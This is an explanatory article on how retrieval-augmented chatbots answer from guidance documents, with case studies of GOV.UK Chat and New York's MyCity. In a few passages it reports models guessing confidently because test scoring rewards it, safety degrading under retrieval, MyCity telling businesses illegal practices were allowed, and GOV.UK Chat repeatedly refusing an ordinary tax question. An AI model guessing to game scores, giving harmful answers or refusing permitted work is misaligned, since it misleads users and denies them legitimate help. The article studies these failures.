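# Generating advice from expert guidance documents: how retrieval works and what grounding guarantees

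## How an answer is built from expert guidance

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a computer system searches a collection of documents and a language model then writes an answer from the passages found. Organisations use it for chatbots that answer from published text, such as GOV.UK Chat in Britain. The collection often consists of guidance documents, in which a recognised expert or official body sets out what to do in a class of situations. Clinical guidelines, benefit rules and professional handbooks are examples. Organisations hope the answer will be as reliable as the guidance, but several separate steps lie between the guidance and the answer, and each can fail while the others work.

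### Why a language model needs documents

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is in a given text. It writes by choosing a probable next word, adding it to the text and repeating. Its developers set its parameters, the numbers inside it, by training it on an enormous body of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. The model's own knowledge is what it has learned by the end of this training, and it isn't stored as a list of facts that an operator could open and correct.

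Such a model can be fluent and wrong because grammar is easier to learn than facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in a simpler task, sorting candidate statements into valid and invalid ones. A model sorts spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from its first round of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training text mentions them often. The amount of a small local grant is presumably more like a birthday, because few pages mention it and it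 changes.

Later training reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to how tests are scored. Most popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when unsure. When they asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, each gave a different wrong answer.

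Sources disagree about whether hallucinations, the usual name for these plausible falsehoods, can be eliminated, though the disagreement is partly about wording. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it does not know. Both can be right, since a model that declines still has not given the true answer.

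Current results suggest that knowing the answer and declining when unsure are separate skills. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the best model in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, implies that it gets about 12% wrong. A different model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a low rate means that the model mostly declined to answer when it did not know.

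Readers can tell little from an answer's wording about whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly downloadable models 142 factual questions and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance.

### From question to answer

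RAG adds relevant text to the model's prompt and leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged. First, the operator collects the documents, cuts them into passages that the system can index and fetch separately, and builds the index. When a question arrives, the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it and returns the top k. The system then joins an instruction, these passages and the question into a single prompt, and the model writes its answer as a continuation.

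An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write this standard pipeline as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

r = G(i, D_k, q)

Here q is the user's question, and D_k is the set of k passages that the retriever returned, {d_1, d_2, …, d_k}. The operator supplies the instruction i, which in this case includes the sentence "You should only use the following documents." G is the language model, and r is its response. Without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(i′, q), with a different instruction i′, and the answer can draw only on the question and the model's own knowledge.

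The formula leaves out every passage outside the top k. If k is five and the decisive passage ranks sixth, that passage has no effect on the answer. G is the same model in both versions, so it can still draw on its own knowledge. An instruction to use only the documents is more input text, which the model may not follow. In a sample of harmful answers that An and colleagues examined, models given that instruction frequently added material of their own. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states that its statistical argument about guessing also covers search-and-retrieval models. When the passages do not settle a question, the model still has to guess or decline.

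The method and its name come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and trained their system to work with the top five or ten. Their design differed from the one now standard. In one of its two variants, the model scored a candidate answer y to a question x once for each passage z, and the system added up the scores, giving more weight to passages that the retriever rated highly:

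p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages z

Lewis and colleagues also trained part of the retriever and the language model together. The pipeline that An and colleagues describe gives the model all k passages at once. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, still use the 2020 design as the baseline for describing 128 influential studies.

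### What its users hoped for

People who adopted RAG wanted fewer inventions, current information and sources that a reader could check. The 2020 paper has something on each. For the first, human evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written with retrieval and one by a plain language model. They judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain version in 7.1%. (The plain model was tiny by present standards, so the size of the gap means little today.)

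Lewis and colleagues also tested whether replacing the documents updates the answers. They listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the system who held each one, first with an index of the 2016 Wikipedia and then, without retraining, with one from 2018. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. Replacing the documents is therefore a quick way to update the answers, but if an operator forgets to do it, the system will give outdated answers in fluent prose.

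The argument that the system's sources can be checked rests on its design, since the passages are ordinary text that a reader can inspect and an operator can edit. But one result in the paper complicates this argument. On a standard set of questions, the system got 11.8% right even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text out, and it is one for a quiz. But someone asking about entitlement to public money would have a correct sentence that no retrieved passage supported, and no way to tell it from an incorrect one.

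Most of the evidence on RAG comes from encyclopedic tasks like these. In the review by Brown and colleagues, 27% of the studies covered general knowledge-intensive tasks and another 16% covered open-domain question answering. Medicine accounted for 9%, and one study covered legal question answering. Results from the general and open-domain tasks may not apply to expert guidance.

### What is different about guidance

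Unlike "Lima is the capital of Peru", a sentence of expert guidance is seldom true for every reader or complete without the text around it. Its rules have conditions and exceptions, sometimes pages away from the rule they modify. Guidance also comes in editions, and an old edition can look exactly like the current one. It is written for particular readers, so a dosing table for hospital doctors may be accurate but wrong to read out to a parent.

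An invented leaflet about a home-repair grant will serve as the example from here on. It has four rules:

- The grant pays £500.
- It pays nothing if total household income exceeds £30,000.
- Tenants need the landlord's consent.
- This 2026 edition replaces one that paid £400.

Suppose a tenant writes, "I rent my flat and earn £24,000. Can I get the repair grant?" Under the leaflet's rules, the answer depends on the household's total income, which the tenant hasn't given. If the tenant lives alone and has no other income, they meet the income rule and still need the landlord's consent. If a partner in the same household earns £9,000, the total is £33,000 and the tenant gets no grant. A good answer would give the grant amount, mention the consent, and either ask about the rest of the household's income or state the limit clearly enough for the tenant to apply it.

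### Five conditions for a good answer

For the tenant to get that answer, five conditions have to hold.

1. The guidance is sound and current. If the collection contains only the £400 edition, flawless work afterwards will still produce the wrong amount.
2. The retriever returns the right passages. The tenant's message mentions renting and earnings, so a passage headed "How much you can get" might rank too low to reach the model.
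3. The claims in the answer match the passages. The model must not turn "household income" into "your income", which is an easy slip and here a costly one.
4. The answer leaves out nothing decisive. A reply about the £500 and the landlord can be accurate in every word and still omit the income limit.
5. The answer fits the person's case, including the facts that the person did not think to mention.

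Engineers who build these systems report failures at most of these points. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) draws on case studies to list failures, including questions the documents cannot answer, passages that rank too low, answers the model fails to extract from the text it was given, and answers that are not wrong but omit available information. A later review, *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026), rates poor ranking as a very frequent retrieval failure, missing content and out-of-date indexes as frequent ones, and misread questions as hard to detect.

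The nearest evidence for the fifth condition is indirect. Sadi and colleagues asked each of their questions twice, once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on only 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing. These figures do not transfer directly, because an unnamed chief is a more obvious gap than an unmentioned partner and the models had no documents to work from, but they give some reason to doubt that a model will ask about the partner unprompted.

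A further question, separate from all five, is whether the system should answer the request at all. Someone might ask it to write a letter of consent in the landlord's name, without the landlord's knowledge. The system ought to refuse, even if the leaflet is current, the retrieval exact and the letter well fitted to the case. Refusal here means declining a request because it is harmful, which differs from abstaining because the documents do not contain the answer. Good documents do not ensure that a system refuses when it should. An and colleagues tested eleven models on more than 5,000 harmful questions and found that most of them gave unsafe answers more often when working from retrieved passages, even when the passages were harmless.

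Five conditions are demanding even when each one usually holds. Suppose that each held 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five would then hold together in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59% of cases. This is an illustration and not an estimate; nobody has measured these five rates for a typical system. Real failures are probably not independent, since a badly worded question can spoil both the retrieval and the fit. If all the failures fell on the same questions, the system would still succeed 90% of the time. If no two ever coincided, it would succeed only 50% of the time. Under independence, a builder who wants 90% overall needs about 98% at each step.

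### Four properties of an answer

"Grounded" and "accurate" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Four properties of an answer need separate names, because an answer can have any one of them and lack another.

Groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. For example, the answer "The grant pays £500, and the money arrives within six weeks" makes two claims. If the passages support the amount but contain nothing about timing, groundedness is one half.

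The claim about six weeks might still be correct, meaning true regardless of what the passages contain. A claim can also be false even though the passages support it. If the retriever returns the superseded edition, for example, the passages fully support the false claim "The grant pays £400", and a check that compares the answer only with those passages will pass it.

An adequate answer needs certain facts, and completeness is the share of them that an answer contains. The tenant needs at least three: the grant amount, the income limit and the requirement for the landlord's consent. "The grant pays £500, and you will need your landlord's consent" contains two of these but omits the income limit. Both claims are correct and grounded, but a household with an income of £33,000 would wrongly expect to receive the grant.

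Applicability is whether a piece of guidance fits the circumstances of the person asking. "Tenants need the landlord's consent" is true and well supported, but it is no use to somebody who owns the house. That mismatch is easy to spot if the person mentions owning. The tenant on £24,000 is a harder case, because whether they have a partner with £9,000 isn't stated in the message, the leaflet or the answer, so comparing the three can't settle it.

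## Two government services that answer from official guidance

Britain and New York City have released chatbots that answer the public's questions about official rules. Britain's GOV.UK Chat opened to all users of the GOV.UK phone app in 2026 after two public pilots, and its builders have described its parts in some detail. New York released its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 and took it down in early 2026, after journalists found it telling businesses they could do things the law forbids.

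### How GOV.UK Chat builds an answer

The main accounts of the design are the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the team that built the service, and a technical record published in October 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Both describe the version the public tried in the app in 2025, so some details may have changed since.

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and the chatbot searches only about 100,000 of them. A filter reads the metadata (the labels attached to each page) and removes whole types of document, mainly to keep personal data away from the language model but also to exclude content that is unsuitable for a chatbot. *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, points out that the chatbot draws on the tax authority's public guidance but not its detailed manuals,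 so it may not suit complex questions.

Software then splits the pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, about seven to a page. A prototype the team tested in 2023 used whole pages. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), it sometimes failed to answer because a page was too long. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the index. This keeps the index current, but the chatbot can still draw on a page that its department has neglected. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) warns departments that the chatbot "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK".

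Suppose a new parent asks what help they can get, and the guidance is spread over three departments. The system first checks for patterns typical of personal data, such as an email address or a string of 16 digits, and rejects the message if it finds one. A guardrail blocks inappropriate questions. The language model also acts as a router, choosing from a fixed set of responses to classify the message as, for example, a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer. The chatbot declines requests for advice and tries to offer another way forward. After the first pilot, the team also enabled it to ask a clarifying question when a message is ambiguous.

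If the question calls for GOV.UK content, the retriever searches for passages with a similar meaning, even if the wording differs. A second step adjusts the ranking by weighting each document type. The team reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and worked out the weights with content design specialists so that more current and relevant material would rank higher.

The language model, which in the 2025 version was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, receives each passage with a description of its page and the headings above it. This is useful because a heading such as "If you rent" can contain a condition that the passage below it does not repeat. The prompt includes instructions to base the answer only on the guidance and, according to DSIT's record, to ignore the model's training data. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, wrote that prompting ensured the 2023 prototype "relied mainly on the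 context", though it probably did not rely on it exclusively.

Where the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant pages. Every answer links to the pages it draws on. Before the user sees the answer, a second guardrail uses a language model to check it for advice, unsuitable language or tone, and poor quality. With these steps, answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The team is considering showing each answer as the model writes it, but would have to redesign some of the guardrails, presumably because they check finished answers.

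### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on both pilots. The first used a web version in 2024. The second, in October 2025, gave people a test copy of the phone app for four weeks.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
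| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

In the first pilot, the team also ran 99 remote tests, each with five timed tasks, and asked 15 people to keep diaries for a week.

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76%, which the team calls its earliest benchmark, to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, but the team does not say what share each judged. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. The remaining 10% therefore includes both false and incomplete answers, and without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how often the chatbot states something untrue.

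The starting accuracy is also a little unclear. *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, put accuracy in the first user test, in November 2023, at 80%. The two figures may come from different samples or scoring rules. The team changed the models, passages, retrieval and prompt between 2023 and 2025, and it credits both its own work and better models for the improvement, but the figures do not show how much each change contributed.

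Users need the chatbot to answer as well as to be accurate, and it answered 88% of in-scope questions (those covered by government guidance). If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the questions it answered, then about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79). The team does not say whether the two figures should be combined this way.

The satisfaction figures deserve less weight. In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the team analysed only 45 people's responses. The percentages correspond to 33 and 29 people, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

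Another limitation is that the organisation that built the chatbot also published the results. In a later ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd (2026) mentions "independent evaluation" as well as user testing, but does not name the evaluator or give a result.

### Results since the launch

The chatbot became available in the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gave no figure. In August the Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental and gave no new accuracy figure. The more detailed evidence since the launch comes from small tests by outsiders, mostly on tax.

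The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers. One was good. When LITRG asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors might still require a return.

LITRG also asked whether capital gains tax, a tax on the increase in an asset's value, would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot wrongly replied that no tax would be due. The law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due even though no money changes hands. This is an error of correctness, because the claim is false as a general rule and more information about the person asking would not have made it true.

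The third answer has a different problem, one of applicability. LITRG asked whether a person whose pension is £33,000 has to pay back the winter heating payment, and the chatbot answered no. That is true if the pension is the person's only income. But the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so someone with another £3,000 from savings or a part-time job would have to repay. This closely resembles the case of the tenant whose partner's earnings decide whether they get the repair grant. The chatbot did go on to suggest checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but LITRG worried that people would read only the first line.

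Others had also complained that the chatbot gives a definitive answer before the context. HMRC's *Guidance Strategy Forum notes* (2026), from a late May meeting between the tax authority and outside users of its guidance, record a promise to investigate these complaints. Putting the condition first might help, though a router that prompted users for details of other income would help more.

A writer at Which?, a consumer organisation, found the chatbot's answer on rental income incomplete. It correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but it didn't say that a landlord must choose between that allowance and deducting actual expenses. It also omitted the special treatment of mortgage interest. When the writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the chatbot repeatedly declined, once because the response did not meet its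 content guidelines. This is an ordinary question, so the guardrails seem to block some useful answers. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, reports further complaints from the tax expert Dan Neidle about answers on childcare thresholds and capital gains tax.

LITRG judged accuracy on its questions to be below 90%, but it published no rate and acknowledged that its sample was small and covered only tax. Its finding and the 90% overall figure could both be right. If a quarter of all questions concerned tax and the chatbot got 75% of those right, it would need 95% on everything else to reach 90% overall. A published breakdown of accuracy by topic would show whether the two findings are consistent.

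### How general models do on the same subjects

People can also put these questions to a general chatbot, so judging GOV.UK Chat fairly requires comparing the two. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) provides part of that comparison. The project came from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and its partners. The researchers had a language model write 22,066 questions with reference answers, working from 2,781 GOV.UK pages and imitating the style of real posts on forums such as Reddit. Each question has an invented asker with a specified age, education, income and region.

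They tested 11 models, seven on 7,355 questions and four ChatGPT models on 500. The models had to answer from their own knowledge, without any passages. Another model split each answer into claims and compared them with the reference answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer contains unsupported claims or covers too little.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Every model's median was higher than its average, which means most answers scored well while a minority scored very badly. Models almost never abstained; the highest rate was 1.4%. They also wrote far more than the official text contained, adding an average of 5 to 17 claims per answer.

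The scores are probably too high. Claude's answers made about 17 more claims than the reference answers, which averaged only 500 characters, yet the judging model marked most of those claims as supported. It must often have matched several claims to the same official fact. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of those being tested.

Individual errors help illustrate the low scores. The Open Data Institute reports that one model told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it is not. The same model gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the deadline. Another wrongly said that adding a former partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers put 22 questions to leading chatbots. They also found chatbots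 presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and outdated information as current.

The benchmark also provides some evidence about short answers, though less than its publicity suggests. The researchers showed each of the eleven models three example answers, after which six made fewer claims. Five of those six scored lower, by between 0.006 and 0.045. Four of the five models that made more claims improved. The Open Data Institute wrote in its summary that accuracy dropped when researchers forced the models to be more concise, but the researchers did not tell them to be brief.

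Length and score mostly moved together, but Majithia and colleagues call the relationship indeterminate, and their caution seems right. The examples changed the style of the answers as well as their length. Longer answers also have more chances to cover the reference facts, which would raise their scores even if the model were no more reliable. The models had no documents, so the result is of little help in deciding whether a system like GOV.UK Chat should keep its answers short.

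GOV.UK Chat's 90% is the share of real users' questions that got a fully adequate answer, while Claude's 0.87 is an average of partial credit on synthetic questions, so the three-point difference doesn't measure what retrieval adds. The Government Digital Service says its chatbot beats widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it didn't publish the scores in that account. The benefit of the documents is therefore plausible but unquantified.

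### New York's MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams's administration released the MyCity chatbot so that business owners could easily check the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of a larger overhaul of the city's digital services. In 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found that following some of its answers would break the law.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes several of these failures. The chatbot indicated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It told users that a business could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law forbids this. It also could not answer the basic question of what the minimum wage is.

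The city kept the chatbot online for almost two more years. Adams argued that officials would find and fix the problems. Staff improved some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a notice telling users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice.

In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited it as a saving when he presented a plan for the city's $12 billion budget gap. He said it cost around half a million dollars, but earlier reports had put the cost of building its foundations alone at nearly $600,000. By 4 February 2026 the city had removed it, leaving a notice that the "beta test has ended" and a pointer to the city's website.

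The Markup's account does not identify the documents behind the chatbot's answers or explain how the chatbot used them. The answer about cash might have been wrong because the collection lacked the 2020 law, the retriever failed to find it, or the model did not use it. Each problem would need a different fix.

### What separates the two services

The two governments differed most clearly in how they tested and released their chatbots. The Government Digital Service began with a dozen outside users, invited 1,000 more, then ran the two public pilots. It made the chatbot available in the app for seven weeks, without promoting it, before the official launch. Before that launch, it had also set limits on what the chatbot would answer. It published criteria for a good answer and an accuracy figure, with the weaknesses described above. New York added disclaimers and tighter limits after the press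 reports. The Markup mentions no accuracy figure from the city.

Both chatbots carried warnings, but these may have little effect. In the 2023 experiment, some users of GOV.UK Chat dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

The errors themselves also look similar. Telling someone that a gift of a house is free of capital gains tax and telling a shop that it may refuse cash are both confident mistakes about the law. MyCity may well have made such mistakes far more often, as its failure on the minimum wage suggests. But the journalists in New York and the tax specialists in Britain were both looking for faults, and neither group published an error rate. The case for trusting GOV.UK Chat more rests on its builders' testing, which outsiders can't repeat because the test questions and ideal answers are not public.

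Outsiders can't trace the cause of a particular mistake, either. They can read the answer about the sister's house and follow its links, but they can't see which passages the retriever returned or how the model used them. The chatbot's staff are better placed to trace mistakes because the system keeps every question and answer, with details of the model's responses, for 12 months.

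## Choosing and preparing the guidance documents

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of a guidance chatbot has to decide which documents to include and how to cut them into passages. Later steps can't make up for a missing document.

### How much to include

A small collection from one recognised body is easy to vet but may leave questions unanswered. A large one covers more and brings in weaker material. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo: Guide-RAG*, tested this trade-off on long COVID, an illness for which the evidence on treatment is still thin. They had the model GPT-4o answer 20 questions, written by a specialist physician, in six set-ups:

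- no documents
- one American consensus guideline
- that guideline plus three systematic reviews, which are papers that gather and assess the existing studies
- 110 of the works the guideline cites
- PubMed, a database of more than 39 million biomedical citations
- a web search restricted to peer-reviewed publications

GPT-4o also compared the answers in pairs, judging their relevance, their comprehensiveness and whether the retrieved text supported them. The guideline with three reviews did best overall, winning 57.5% to 65% of its comparisons with the other fixed collections and PubMed. The overall comparison left out the first and last set-ups, which had no retrieved passages to check. The guideline alone won 57.5% of its comparisons with its own references. PubMed was slightly ahead on relevance.

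These margins are thin. A 65% win rate on 20 questions is 13 wins, and a fair coin lands heads at least 13 times in 20 flips about 13% of the time. Nobody compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones. PubMed also needed a different search method, so breadth was not the only difference.

One pair of answers shows the value of curation more clearly than the win rates do. On a question about faulty control of heart rate and blood pressure, the PubMed answer endorsed exercise training and cited a review that had extrapolated from other diseases. Long COVID specialists caution against this because standard exercise programmes can make symptoms worse. The answer from the four chosen documents advised tailoring any activity to the patient. The PubMed answer would probably have passed a groundedness check because it had a real source.

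A guideline's authority is also limited to its region. Heart-disease guidelines from Australia, England and the United States rest on similar evidence but differ on whom to treat, as Chapman, Breslin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparison of Patients Classified as High-Risk between International Cardiovascular Disease Primary Prevention Guidelines*. If its passages don't include where each rule applies, a retrieval system could easily confuse regional rules, as Full Fact found with general chatbots.

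### Old editions

How often an operator needs to refresh the collection depends on the subject. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. They came from living guidelines, in which staff continuously look for new evidence and can revise a single recommendation at any time. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE changed or withdrew it, and the median drug recommendation lasted only 335. An operator who copied the drug advice once a year would have found more than half of it changed or withdrawn by the next copy.

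COVID-19 was an extreme case of guidance going out of date quickly. McFarlane and colleagues cite a median life of five years for ordinary NICE guidelines, and *Updated recommendations*, an older study of nine revised guidelines, found a median of 7.2 years between versions.

If the old edition stays in the index, the retriever can barely distinguish it from the new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days", where a question matches both versions almost equally well. The same paper reports that *VersionRAG* (2025), which tracks document versions, correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

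An outdated passage can also spoil an answer the model would otherwise have got right. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed. For each question a model answered correctly without documents, they showed it one outdated document. This turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Operators give that kind of instruction to stop models from inventing things, but it also makes an old page in the index more dangerous.

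Putting a publication date on the passage helps little. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The models barely adjusted. Once the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An operator should therefore record when each rule starts and stops applying, as well as when its document came out. These dates need to be accurate, because a ranking that favours recent documents can otherwise promote the wrong edition.

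### When two bodies disagree

Guidelines often disagree. In *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*, Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues (2025) sorted the recommendations of 26 heart-disease guidelines into 124 groups, each on one clinical question. The recommendations were inconsistent in 65% of the groups. That figure includes differences in strength and supporting evidence, and only 9% of the groups were highly inconsistent.

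*Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* found a similar pattern for COVID-19. Of 44 recommendations that addressed the same questions as a reference guideline, 8 agreed with it fully, 28 differed only in strength and 8 recommended the opposite. Differences in strength still matter for a chatbot, because they can change its answer from "consider a scan" to "order a scan".

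Other conflicts appear only when one person falls under two rules. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, translated 12 Chinese guidelines on a class of diabetes drugs into logical rules and used a program to compare them. Only 37 pairs of rules gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients. Another 2,442 pairs conflicted only for patients who met both rules' conditions, such as someone with kidney disease, a reason to prescribe the drug, and low blood pressure, a reason to avoid it. GPT-5 and two other models found at most 18% of the conflicts in a test set when the rules were mixed with unrelated ones. Newer models may do better, but an operator would be unwise to rely on the model to notice these conflicts.

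One remedy is to use guidance from a single body. That suits a benefits office, where one department makes the rules, but in medicine it can hide an unresolved dispute. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system for chronic fatigue syndrome that was meant to show such disputes. NICE now rules out graded exercise therapy for the illness, reversing its earlier guideline, and disagrees with a German institute about behavioural therapy.

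Chen wrote a register of four disputes and marked the passages involved. If a question contains a phrase listed in the register and the retrieved passages support different positions, the system instructs the model to present both positions and name their sources. If no listed phrase appears, the system ranks the marked passages lower, so a patient who describes the therapy in unusual words may never learn of the dispute.

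An automated judge scored the system at 95.3% on 1,200 questions, against 91.1% for the same language model without documents. But blinded human raters scored the model without documents slightly higher, at 94.1% against 93.6% for the system. The register is at least easy for a person to inspect and correct. Chen also argues for keeping superseded editions, which would let a chatbot explain what has changed. Given the results on outdated documents, that seems wise only if every old passage is marked with the date it stopped applying.

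### Cutting the documents into passages

The simplest way to split a document into passages is to cut it at a fixed length, regardless of content. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes two refinements. One overlaps the passages, repeating the end of each at the start of the next. The other, "small-to-big" retrieval, searches short passages, which are easier to match, and then gives the model a longer stretch of text around the match. Another method cuts at the document's headings. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) notes that this works if the document's structure reliably shows where the subject changes.

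The repair-grant leaflet shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the retriever returns two passages and that a short fixed length happens to cut the leaflet into these four:

1. The repair grant pays £500.
2. It pays nothing if total household income exceeds £30,000.
3. Tenants need the landlord's consent.
4. This 2026 edition replaces one that paid £400.

The tenant asks, "I rent my flat and earn £24,000. Can I get the repair grant?" Passage 1 matches "repair grant" and passage 3 matches the mention of renting. Passage 2 no longer contains the word that "It" stands for, so it could easily rank third. Working from the other two, the model then writes, "Yes. The grant pays £500, and you'll need your landlord's consent." Both retrieved sentences are true, but the answer is wrong if a partner's earnings take the household over the limit.

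Cutting along the headings gives different passages:

1. How much you can get: The repair grant pays £500. It pays nothing if total household income exceeds £30,000.
2. If you rent: Tenants need the landlord's consent.
3. About this leaflet: This 2026 edition replaces one that paid £400.

The retriever can now return the amount, the limit and the consent rule in two passages, so the model can write, "You can get £500 if your household's total income is no more than £30,000 and your landlord consents." A one-sentence overlap would also have worked, because the first passage would have included the limit. Neither method helps if the exception is in another chapter.

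The evidence comes from small tests, but they agree that cutting documents by content works better than cutting them at a fixed length. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* compared four methods on 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. Fixed-length cutting did worst. The best method adapted its cuts to the meaning of the text and added small headings, but only half of its answers were fully accurate. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* tested retrieval from an anaesthesia textbook and reports success on 10 of 10 questions after cutting by meaning and 8 of 10 after fixed-length cutting.

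### Labels, tables and cross-references

GOV.UK Chat sends the headings along with each passage, which guards against the common error of losing context. When Xie and Du checked 565 of their extracted rules, they found errors in 111, and 63 of those were missing context, such as a condition stated only in a heading. For example, a recommendation under "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for everyone. *SafeLLM* (2026) describes an index that stores each section's exact wording with its title and a typical question it answers.

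Other labels record where a passage came from and how much weight it has. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built one version of their index by splitting the recommendation tables from four European heart guidelines into 547 separate recommendations, each kept with its strength and level of evidence. For the grant leaflet, useful labels would include the issuing body, the area covered, the intended reader and the rules' start and end dates.

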